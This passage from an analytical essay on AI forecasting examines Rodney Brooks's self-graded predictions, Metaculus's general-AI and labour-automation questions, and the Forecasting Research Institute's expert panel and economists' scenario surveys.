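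Some flaws in the method don't depend on his honesty. Only one of the 18 predictions in his table on cars has a BY date (a latest date), so the other 17 can't be proved wrong by a delay. He gave NET ("no earlier than") 2027 for electric cars reaching 30% of American sales, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. If the share doubles every four to five years, as he has estimated, it would reach 30% between about 2032 and 2034, but his prediction would be correct even if it never did.

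Brooks sometimes marks a NET date as too optimistic when years pass and nothing happens, though he has no rule for how many years that takes. This is how he can conclude that his predictions were "a little too optimistic" overall, even though most of them only set an earliest date.

Another problem is that Brooks scores his own forecasts. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 AI researchers would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning. In January 2022 he named transformers, the design behind today's language models, as a candidate, but added that he would probably give himself a bad grade if the only candidates were derivatives of deep learning. Two years later he called ChatGPT and similar systems the "indisputable next big thing", and he now counts the prediction as correct. A judge who had only the 2018 wording might well have marked it wrong, because these systems are deep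 learning models built from transformers.

The list is less useful for planning because it gives no probabilities. Someone who thought ten-city service would most likely arrive in 2026 and someone who thought it would never arrive could both have written NET 2025 and scored the same. If the first person had instead given it a 10% chance by the end of 2024, 50% by the end of 2026 and 90% by 2035, and the second had given it 1% by each of those dates, the first would now have a much better score. A city could also have used those probabilities to decide when to start writing rules.

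### Four time scales

In August 2026 Brooks set out the general view behind his dates, which is that technologies develop on four time scales and that people make bad predictions when they apply the speed of one to another.

| Time scale | How long it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 10 to 20 years from a new idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer | The first computational models of neurons date from 1943, and deep learning took over image labelling in 2012 |
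| Hype | About a year in his main example | AI agents went from no bus advertisements in San Francisco in mid-2025 to nearly all the AI ones |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous large-scale deployment | Household electricity and container shipping |

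The research scale roughly covers the time up to a capability date, though a solid laboratory demonstration may still fall short of what a real setting requires. The third scale is the adoption delay. According to Brooks, people confuse the scales because a "gold rush" of major improvements, arriving every six months or so, often follows once a technology works in the laboratory, and it is easy to assume that use will grow at the same speed.

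These lengths are less informative than his 2018 tables because they combine very different settings. Twenty years for software is too long for ChatGPT, or for the note-taking tools that doctors adopted within two or three years. Brooks could reply that few businesses have rebuilt their work around such tools, which may be true. But that is a stricter standard than having many users, and he doesn't say in the essay what share of businesses would be enough.

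A reader asked in the comments whether cycles were getting shorter, so that a change that once took 20 to 50 years might now take ten, especially with generative AI. Brooks compared the reader to people who want to be alive when Jesus returns. He told the reader "You are wrong" and called the idea the "this time is different" mistake.

That is a reasonable answer to someone who believes AI must be exceptional because they are living through it. Brooks has watched confident predictions about AI fail for fifty years, and the reader offered little evidence. But the reader was asking about a trend, and Brooks's examples can't show whether there is one, because he chose them to illustrate long delays and doesn't compare older technologies with newer ones of the same kind.

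His scorecards have better evidence, both for and against his views on deployment. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the end of 2017 and 582 times by the end of 2025. The total grew by about 38% a year, which Brooks admits he didn't foresee. Engineers meant IPv6, a new internet addressing system, to replace the old one by about 2003, but the old one still carried more than half of all traffic in 2024. He also points out that Germany fired more than 3,000 V-2 rockets in eight months during the Second World War. The IPv6 and V-2 examples support his doubts that deployment is getting faster, but the two rocket examples count against his view that large-scale deployment reliably takes decades.

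His reply also leaves out the best reason to think AI could be different, which is that AI may do some of the work of developing and deploying itself. METR's study of Anthropic already provides some evidence of this in research.

There is much less evidence of it on the roads. Waymo's Thirumalai argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still make things up, and that a car's mistakes, unlike a chatbot's, have direct physical consequences. Companies such as Wayve and Waabi are betting that larger general models will get them to driverless service faster, but Waymo remains far ahead of them in public service. Brooks may therefore be right about taxis and home robots and wrong about AI research. In 2018 he would probably have given them separate dates.

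## Metaculus: one question on general AI, many on American jobs

Brooks gave no probabilities and scored his own forecasts. On Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, people forecast in probabilities and can read the rules for deciding the outcome before they answer. The site has a well-known single date for general AI and dozens of separate forecasts for American jobs, but the date and the job forecasts don't fit together very well.

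### How many forecasts become one

Anyone can register on Metaculus and forecast. On a question about a date, each person enters a probability distribution over possible dates. The site combines these into a "Community Prediction", which it describes as the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones.

Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%. The ordinary median is 30%. If the two highest answers are the newest, and each counts three times as much as an older one, the weighted median is 60%, because the three older answers carry a third of the total weight. The Community Prediction can therefore change quickly after important news, even if most users haven't returned to the question.

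### Four tests for one system

About 1,900 people have forecast the platform's best-known AI question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which opened in August 2020. A copy of its rules appears in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on a site where people bet play money on future events. Under that wording, a single system has to pass four tests:

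- a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine;
- robotic assembly of a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read;
- an average of at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject;
- correct programs at the first attempt for at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of coding exercises.

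AI has in effect passed the exam and the coding test. Metaculus has a separate question on the exam, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), and in July 2025 its 86 forecasters had a median date of July 28, 2025. The 75% rule could still cause an argument, because some of the exam's official answers are wrong, particularly in virology. Companies rarely report APPS scores any more, but models that can complete software tasks lasting a day or more should have little trouble with interview problems.

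It is less clear whether a current model could pass the Turing test. Users commenting on Manifold's *AGI When* point out that GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version, though one user who tried it thought the human participants weren't very sharp. Nobody seems to have run the two-hour version with images and audio. A current model might pass if its developers trained it to hide its speed and breadth of knowledge, but they have little commercial reason to do so.

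The model car is the test that AI most clearly hasn't passed. When Rivière and Denain reviewed furniture assembly in February 2026, the best robot they found could position one type of plank while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles. Generalist's *The Robots Build Now, Too* describes a robot that comes closer by watching a person build a small Lego structure and then copying it. A model car has many more kinds of parts, and the robot would have to work from instructions instead of a finished example.

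People may also dispute what counts as a successful demonstration. A robotics expert told Scientific American that robots usually learn a delicate task after a person has guided them through it hundreds of times. A company could perhaps train a robot on hundreds of builds of the same Ferrari, and the robot could then complete the required demonstration without the "general robotic capabilities" that the rules also mention.

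The rules don't allow a developer to combine a robot controller with a separate system that takes the exams. The same system must be able to explain its exam answers and describe its progress while it builds. This looks easier than it did in 2020, because general models can now direct robots. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes two tests at Anthropic with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks at all, and people needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one by itself in under ten minutes. It failed to reposition a ball, so handling objects was still the weak point.

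One system has to pass every test, so the date depends on the last test to be passed, and the question has become largely a forecast about robotic assembly. A much smaller group, 19 people, has forecast a similar ability in Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, with a median of August 13, 2030. That is close to the current median for general AI, but the two are only loosely comparable, because a robot on sale has to meet a higher standard than a single successful demonstration.

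The question could also resolve without anyone building a car, either through a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could pass, or through a majority vote by a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chose. The official date would then be the day the developers first described the system publicly, which might be long before the vote.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because it includes robotics, so a system could do remote jobs or scientific research without qualifying. AI's success with a Millennium Prize problem supports this criticism. The definition is too lax because none of the tests requires long projects or new scientific ideas. The second criticism now matters less because models have become much better at long tasks, but the robotics test remains.

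### An easier target, and how both dates have moved

Anthony (2020) set an easier target in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes such a system as one that can do things a typical college graduate finds easy. The system has to pass a less demanding Turing test, work out what pronouns refer to in tricky sentences, do well on the maths section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

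By February 2026 AI had passed every test except the game, according to a tally by the business professor Ethan Mollick in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Mollick credits three different models, so the results don't strictly satisfy the one-system rule, but a current model could probably pass all three tests. Specialised programs mastered the game years ago. The date now depends on whether somebody gets a general model to play it, which is not what most people asking about AGI want to know.

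These are the medians for both questions, with the range that contains the middle half of the probability where it is available:

| When people forecast | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | | 2050 |
| 2022 | mid-2057 | October 2042 |
| 2023 | October 2031 | January 2026 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | |
| July 2025 | | May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) |
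| October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | October 2027 |
| June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) |
| October 2026 | November 8, 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | September 3, 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| December 2026 | April 15, 2030 | |

The figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder, and the rest from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) and other Metaculus pages. 80,000 Hours adds that in 2020 the median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away, so the forecast date has since moved roughly 40 years earlier. The date for weakly general AI has moved more than 20 years earlier.

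Most of this change happened between 2022 and 2023, when language models improved quickly and the forecast date for general AI moved almost 26 years earlier in about a year. The date has changed little overall since then. The median forecast in December 2026 is 11 days later than the one in February 2025, although the median was in 2033 for part of the time between.

If forecasters are following the rules closely, robotics could explain why the date moved so little during such rapid progress elsewhere. The median's later move, from February 2033 to November 2030 between June and October 2026, is harder to explain. There was a run of AI results in mathematics in those months, but no known breakthrough in robotic assembly. Forecasters may expect automated research to speed up robotics, as people who favour a single date argue it will. Users have listed the AI Futures Project's November forecast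 on the question's page as a reason to expect general AI sooner. But some people may be answering the title, "general AI", without thinking much about the Ferrari assembly task, and we can't tell how many from the published median.

The choice of forecasters also matters. In 2022, 33 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy) gave general AI a 25% chance by 2048 under the same definition, according to 80,000 Hours. A year later Samotsvety, another group with a strong record, gave it about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two forecasts may explain some of the difference, but Samotsvety's members were also more interested in AI than the superforecasters, as Metaculus users seem to be.

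### Forecasts for fifteen occupations

In April 2026 Metaculus launched 93 questions about American work, with forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* presents the results, which cover employment, pay, working hours, education and the use of AI.

The Hub divides employment into 15 occupational groups, chosen from the 830 occupations in a yearly survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Metaculus wanted a varied set of large occupations, including some that researchers rate as highly exposed to AI, some that they don't, and some that are often in the news. It will also use the BLS survey to determine the outcomes. If the bureau redefines an occupation, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories, which should prevent a sudden change like the one that new employment data caused in China's robot ranking.

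The Hub's main page gives a median forecast of 4% lower total employment in 2035 than in 2025. That text is older than the site's statistics page, where the median on December 5, 2026 was a fall of 2.2%, with a middle half from an 11.3% fall to a 4.5% rise. Some of the forecasts by occupation on that date were:

| Occupation | Change by 2030 | Change by 2035 | Middle half for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
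| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| Financial specialists | −3.3% | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% |
| Services sales representatives | −2.3% | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% |
| Laborers and movers, including warehouse workers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% |
| School teachers | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% |
| Physicians | +2.1% | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% |
| Engineers | +3.7% | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% |
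| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% |

The ranges matter at least as much as the medians. Forecasters give a 25% chance that the number of software developers will fall by more than 31.8%, and a sizeable chance that it will rise. A college that planned its computing courses around a 10% fall would be ignoring most of the outcomes they consider possible.

Metaculus also compares the "most vulnerable" occupations with the "least vulnerable" by averaging the three lowest forecasts for 2035 and the three highest. On the December figures, the first average is a fall of 9.6% and the second is a rise of 6.9%. Some difference is guaranteed, because Metaculus picks the groups using the same forecasts it then compares. The comparison therefore can't show whether researchers' exposure scores predict job losses.

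At the launch in April, the average forecasts were a fall of 17.2% and a rise of 4.6%. So forecasters now expect much smaller losses in the most vulnerable jobs, even though their forecast date for general AI has come almost three years closer since June. New participants may explain part of the change. Forecasters may also have noticed that employment has held up so far despite much better AI.

### Teachers and warehouse workers

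For most occupations, the Hub's forecasts roughly match exposure scores. One such score measures how much an occupation's tasks and abilities overlap with what generative AI does well. Teachers score high on it and warehouse workers much lower, but forecasters expect warehouse jobs to shrink about twice as much as teaching jobs.

Teachers score highly because they spend much of their time explaining, writing and planning. According to Metaculus, forecasters think schools and parents will still want a person in the classroom, even if AI does more of the teaching. The small fall they predict may have little to do with AI. One forecaster quoted by Metaculus attributes it mainly to demographic change and considers the risk of automation minimal.

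Warehouse workers get low exposure scores because their work is physical. But these scores reflect what AI can do when researchers calculate them, while forecasters looking to 2035 have to allow for better robots. They expect most of the job losses after 2030, which fits the view that robots aren't yet good or cheap enough. In terms of deployment contexts, they expect a long adoption delay for teaching and a late capability date for much warehouse work, neither of which exposure scores measure.

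### What employment leaves out

Employment is a poor guide to what AI can do, because it also depends on birth rates, ageing and demand. Forecasters expect more nurses mainly because Americans are getting older. AI could take over much of nurses' paperwork while hospitals hired more nurses, as happened with radiologists.

To estimate AI's effect on an occupation, we would need to know how employment would have changed without AI. Suppose rising demand for software would have increased the number of developers by 15%. A forecast fall of 10.4% would then mean 22% fewer developers than without AI, since 0.896 ÷ 1.15 = 0.78. If fewer births would have reduced the number of teachers by 3% without AI, the forecast for teachers would imply that AI has almost no effect.

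Metaculus tries to isolate AI's effect on total employment in two ways. First, it compares its forecast with the BLS projection of about 3% growth over a decade, which it treats as a case with little or no AI. Second, it asks conditional questions. According to Metaculus, if AI stops improving on benchmarks, the median forecast for 2035 is a 0.7% rise, 2.9 percentage points above the main forecast. If GDP keeps growing, the median is a 1.2% fall, only one point above the main forecast, so fear of recession doesn't explain most of the predicted decline.

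These differences look smaller once the uncertainty is considered. The middle half of the stagnation forecast ranges from a 5.2% fall to a 6% rise, and different people answered each question. Metaculus plans to repeat the comparison with only its five Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for accuracy and requires to explain their reasoning. It would learn more if it also asked stagnation questions about individual occupations, because the current forecasts don't separate AI's effect on nurses or teachers from other factors.

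Job counts can also miss a reduction in work. Forecasters expect the average working week to be about two hours (roughly 5%) shorter in 2035. Together with 2.2% fewer jobs, that would mean about 7% less paid work.

The Hub does have one direct forecast of AI use. About 15% of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, and the median forecast is that 52% will in 2030 and 67% in 2035. Even this forecast doesn't cover what workers will use AI for, and some forecasters point out that people may not realise their usual software contains AI.

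The Hub also treats the United States as one labour market, apart from a few short-term forecasts for Washington state. "Software developers" covers everyone from a programmer at a start-up to one maintaining a hospital's records, so a national forecast for an occupation still combines many deployment contexts.

### Two forecasts that don't fit together

Metaculus also has a question on American employment five years after AGI arrives. In October 2026, the median forecast from 28 people was that 39.7% of the population would have jobs, about a third less than the roughly 60% who had them in 2025.

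The December median for general AI is April 2030, which implies a 50% chance that it arrives by then. If employment has a 50% chance of falling by at least a third within five years of its arrival, the chance of such a fall by April 2035 is about 25% (50% × 50%). But forecasters on the Hub give a 25% chance to a fall of more than 11.3%.

This calculation assumes that "AGI" means the same thing in both questions and that an early arrival would affect jobs as much as a late one. The forecasters are also different people, and the Hub has only 28 of them. Still, the gap seems too large to ignore. Either the Hub's forecasters expect general AI later than the larger crowd does, or they expect employers to adopt it much more slowly. One Hub forecaster points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, even after digital cameras had made most of their work obsolete.

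A planner who saw only the general AI date might expect mass unemployment by 2035, while one who saw only the Hub's medians might expect a slightly smaller workforce. To find out where they disagree, each could forecast 2035 employment twice, once assuming general AI arrives by 2030 and once assuming it doesn't.

### A large crowd or a clear question

The Hub's questions have few forecasters. Each has between 25 and 63 active ones, while the median for the whole site is 27. Metaculus describes a question with 60 or more as well populated, and only four of the Hub's forecasts reach that number. The general AI question's total of 1,900 isn't directly comparable, because it seems to include people who haven't updated their forecasts for years.

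A larger crowd reduces the effect of one person's odd answer, but it doesn't help if most of the crowd share a mistake or have different events in mind. The Hub's questions are much clearer, since a government survey will show how many nurses there are in 2035. The general AI question uses specific tests, such as a robot building a model car, but these are only weakly connected to what most readers mean by "general AI", and a committee may have to decide the result. Someone planning a nursing school would probably find about 50 forecasts of the number of nurses more useful than 1,900 forecasts on the general AI question.

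Neither crowd has a record at such long range. Metaculus reports that events it rates as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but acknowledges that the Hub's questions run longer than its average question. A 2023 study published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites an analysis that found Metaculus less accurate on some AI questions than on its questions as a whole. Forecasters also have only a weak financial reason to work hard on their 2035 forecasts, since they won't receive the $20,000 in long-term prizes until 2036.

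Having few forecasters on a question may soon matter less. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, so Metaculus could cheaply add forecasts for hundreds of narrower settings. But the paper lists conditional forecasting among the abilities that researchers still need to test, and conditional forecasts are what the Hub most needs to separate the effects of AI from those of an ageing population.

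## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: forecasts of use, field by field

On Metaculus, the people who forecast a date for general AI are mostly different from those who forecast American jobs, which may explain part of the mismatch between the two forecasts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows a fairer comparison because the Forecasting Research Institute asks the same experts both specific and general questions.

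### Who answers, and what they forecast for 2030

The institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. About once a month, panelists receive five or six questions and explain their answers in writing. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys.

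According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the aim is to ask testable questions instead of assessing vague claims about AGI. On most questions about quantities, panelists give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the result. The institute determines the results from outside data or later surveys of the panel, and pays prizes for accuracy.

The experts who replied differed somewhat from those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI risk, made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who answered. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited and 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed.

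Three of the first forecasts concern how much Americans will use AI in 2030:

| Share of the US total | Latest measured value | Median expert forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | roughly 1% in late 2026 | 20% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% in November 2024 | 18% |
| Electricity used to train and run AI | about 1% in 2024 | 7% |

Even the past figure for work hours is uncertain. The study behind it gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and panelists saw an older estimate of 2% when they made their forecasts. A quarter of the experts gave a median forecast of 9% or less for 2030, and another quarter gave one above 30%.

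Economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers as groups. Superforecasters differed more from these experts, but neither group was consistently more optimistic about AI. Superforecasters expected driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, less than half the experts' figure. But they expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

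### How one superforecaster reached 17.3%

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains his ride-hailing forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question counted only vehicles at SAE Level 4 or above, so he first checked whether SAE was likely to change that definition before 2030.

He then looked at the base rate. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, but that estimate counted only Waymo's trips. Waymo publishes good data, but Tesla and others might not, so the final share could be hard to calculate.

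To estimate growth, Mayland read about Waymo's history and looked at how other technologies had spread. Use of a new technology often grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and he judged that driverless taxis were just entering the fast phase. Waymo's figures and a Goldman Sachs analysis suggested that the taxis' share would double every year.

Next he considered what could limit that growth, such as the number of cars companies could build, the money they would need, and regulation. He also imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. It might be too low if regulators were relaxed and Tesla turned cars already on the road into driverless taxis, or too high if a serious accident led to a political backlash.

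His final medians were 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. These match annual doubling from 0.27% (0.27% × 2³ = 2.2% and 0.27% × 2⁶ = 17.3%). The limits apparently kept him from forecasting above that trend but did not lead him to forecast below it. He points out that a single year without growth would make a big difference. It would halve his 2030 figure to 8.6%, close to the median for all superforecasters.

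The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, more than three times Mayland's figure. Mayland thinks the experts gave too little weight to physical and regulatory barriers, and that AI's capabilities build up faster than they are put to use. So far he looks right. The share has roughly doubled each year, from 0.27% to about 1% in two years. To reach 7.3% even by the end of 2027, it would now have to double every four and a half months, and Waymo's growth has slowed this year. The experts' 20% for 2030 is still possible, because it requires only slightly faster growth than Mayland's forecast.

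### The same panel on AGI

In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters and experts gave almost the same answers on AGI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups gave a median 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and the median year if it arrives was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. They had disagreed more on taxis and drugs, where their forecasts differed by about a factor of two, with one group higher on taxis and the other higher on drugs.

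The general and specific forecasts are reasonably consistent for 2030. The median expert gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039 (80% × 25%), and presumably a much smaller one by 2030. The same panel expected AI to assist with only 18% of work hours in 2030 and white-collar employment to grow by 2%.

The panel's general forecasts are less consistent with each other. In February 2026, the median expert gave a 20% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. Three months later, the median expert gave the same chance to AGI by 2039, even though the panel's definition of AGI leaves out physical work. One possible reason is that the "rapid" scenario only had to be the closest of three descriptions to what happens, whereas the date of AGI depends on the last occupations AI masters, and a few difficult ones could delay it for years.

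AI was already progressing faster in software than the panel expected. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest task AI could complete 80% of the time would take a person 3.4 hours. An early version of Mythos nearly reached that before the survey closed. The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. METR's November figure of 27 hours at 50% success would mean nearly seven hours at 80% on the simple curve described earlier, so both dates now look late.

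### If we knew how good AI would be

Economists may disagree about AI's effects because they expect different progress in AI, or because they expect different effects from the same progress. If the first explanation is right, a reliable capability date would resolve most of the disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

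They described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

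An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The researchers reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or difficulties with integration could delay the use of AI. In effect, each scenario specified what AI could do by 2030 but not how long adoption would be delayed. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

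The economists' median forecasts for 2030 were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| US electricity used by AI | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

Going from slow to rapid progress triples the expected use of AI but adds only 1.3 percentage points to growth. The right-hand column also shows that forecasts of use can be unstable. These economists expected AI to assist with 10.1% of work hours, while LEAP's experts had forecast 18% a few months earlier.

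Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the economists expected it to assist with only 62% of work hours in 2050. Superforecasters, who had read the same description of AI in 2030, expected 33%.

Karger and colleagues then measured where the economists' uncertainty came from. They fitted a probability curve to each person's forecasts, combined the curves, and divided the total variance into four parts. For GDP growth in 2030, the shares were:

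| Source of variance | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Which level AI will reach | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4% of the variance. Of those 16.4 percentage points, 16.1 (98%) come from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth, rather than about how fast AI will improve.

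The 0.3% is so low because these economists think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, compared with the other two scenarios combined. If one economist gives rapid progress a 20% chance and another gives it 7%, that difference alone moves their overall growth forecasts apart by only 0.13 points (13% × 1). The economists disagree much more about how high growth would be under rapid progress. A quarter of them expected 2.9% or less, and another quarter expected 4.5% or more.

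The economists' combined forecast is less certain when it assumes rapid AI progress. Its standard deviation for growth in 2030 is 1.5 percentage points with no scenario assumed and 2.0 points in the rapid-progress scenario.

This is good evidence that a capability date would not settle the economic questions for these economists. But the method probably understates how much they disagree about AI progress. Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios because they asked for full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for the forecast without a scenario, so any disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate counts as disagreement about effects. For 2030 this probably matters little, since the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points of growth. A rough calculation suggests combining them accounts for one or two of the 16 percentage points.

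The results for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only in 2030, and two people who choose the same one can still expect very different AI twenty years later. Disagreement about effects appears to account for 40% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, but some of that disagreement may be about AI progress after 2030.

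Each scenario also combines progress in software with progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues found that people who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Actual progress has followed the same pattern, since AI may already have passed the slow scenario's software standard, while robotaxis are far from driving everywhere. Separate scenarios for the two would show how much each matters to the economy.

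Tom Cunningham, an economist, had argued that people disagree mainly about the future of AI, not about economics. He may be right about a wider group than the study's participants. If someone thinks rapid progress would add ten percentage points to growth, changing its probability by 13 percentage points changes their growth forecast by 1.3 points, compared with 0.13 if they think it would add one point. Few people who expect such large effects seem to have taken part, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent the most extreme expectations in the AI industry.

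How much capability matters also depends on the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives LEAP experts' forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. Their median forecast for cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, about 1.5 times as much. Their median chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 rose from 2% to 10%. If these experts are right, a capability date is much more useful for forecasting catastrophe than cybercrime.

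### The record so far

Most of LEAP's main forecasts are for 2030 or later, but AI has already matched or exceeded some of them. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and it had reached 94% by September 2026. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was only five of 15 problems, so the score is a noisy measure of ability, but it is enough to show that the forecast was too low.

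The institute had found the same kind of error in a tournament it ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On three AI benchmarks, the experts had put the chance of the eventual results at 21%, 25% and 44%, and the superforecasters at 9%, 7% and 20%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

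Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000, but the real figure was about 10,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also remained more expensive than they expected. Moving every technology forecast earlier to correct for their errors about AI would have made these forecasts worse. The same could happen within AI, where the panel has been too cautious about software tests and probably too optimistic about taxis in 2027.

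Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better overall than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still didn't beat the trend rule. This somewhat supports Mayland's decision to keep to annual doubling.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecast. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Mayland gave 2027 only a 2% chance because he noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. Todd reports an AI solution in September 2026, but under this rule the question will still resolve as "no" for 2027. Forecasters who correctly foresaw the solution but missed the rule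 will therefore score worse than those who expected AI to be too weak.

The institute misreported a result from the first survey. It had asked experts to predict what percentage of panelists would, in 2030, choose each of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that the figure was a predicted share of votes, not a probability.

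For example, an expert might think that rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it happened, and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The expected share of votes is then 10% × 90% + 90% × 20%, or 27%, nearly three times the 10% chance the expert gives rapid progress. The institute corrected its report in late 2025, but this didn't fully fix the result, because at least one superforecaster had also misread the question and answered with a probability. The AGI question avoids this problem because respondents give the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

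### Does splitting by field help?

Nobody has yet shown that people forecast AI more accurately when they forecast each field separately. LEAP will eventually show which experts are most accurate in each field, but it has no comparison group that starts from a global date. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning forecasters to two groups. One would forecast taxis, work hours and electricity directly, and the other would forecast a date for AGI first and derive the other forecasts from it. Researchers could score both groups on the same outcomes.

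The institute has also studied how to find the questions most worth asking. One method is the conditional tree, in which a forecaster starts with a distant outcome and looks for an earlier event that would greatly change its probability. The forecaster then repeats the search, first assuming that the event happens and then that it doesn't. In a study the institute published in 2024, AI experts and superforecasters used this method to produce 75 questions about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answers would change their minds. On average, the new questions about events up to 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites.

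Forecasters could use the same method for a single deployment context. Suppose a city's planners see a 30% chance that driverless taxis will provide a fifth of the city's rides by 2032. They think there is a 50% chance that their state will permit the taxis by 2028, and their forecast would rise to 50% with permission and fall to 10% without it. If they also see a 50% chance of automated AI research by 2028, but the answer would only change their forecast to 33% or 27%, they would learn much more from the question about permission. For a different outcome, such as the theft of a dangerous model, the question about AI research might be more informative.

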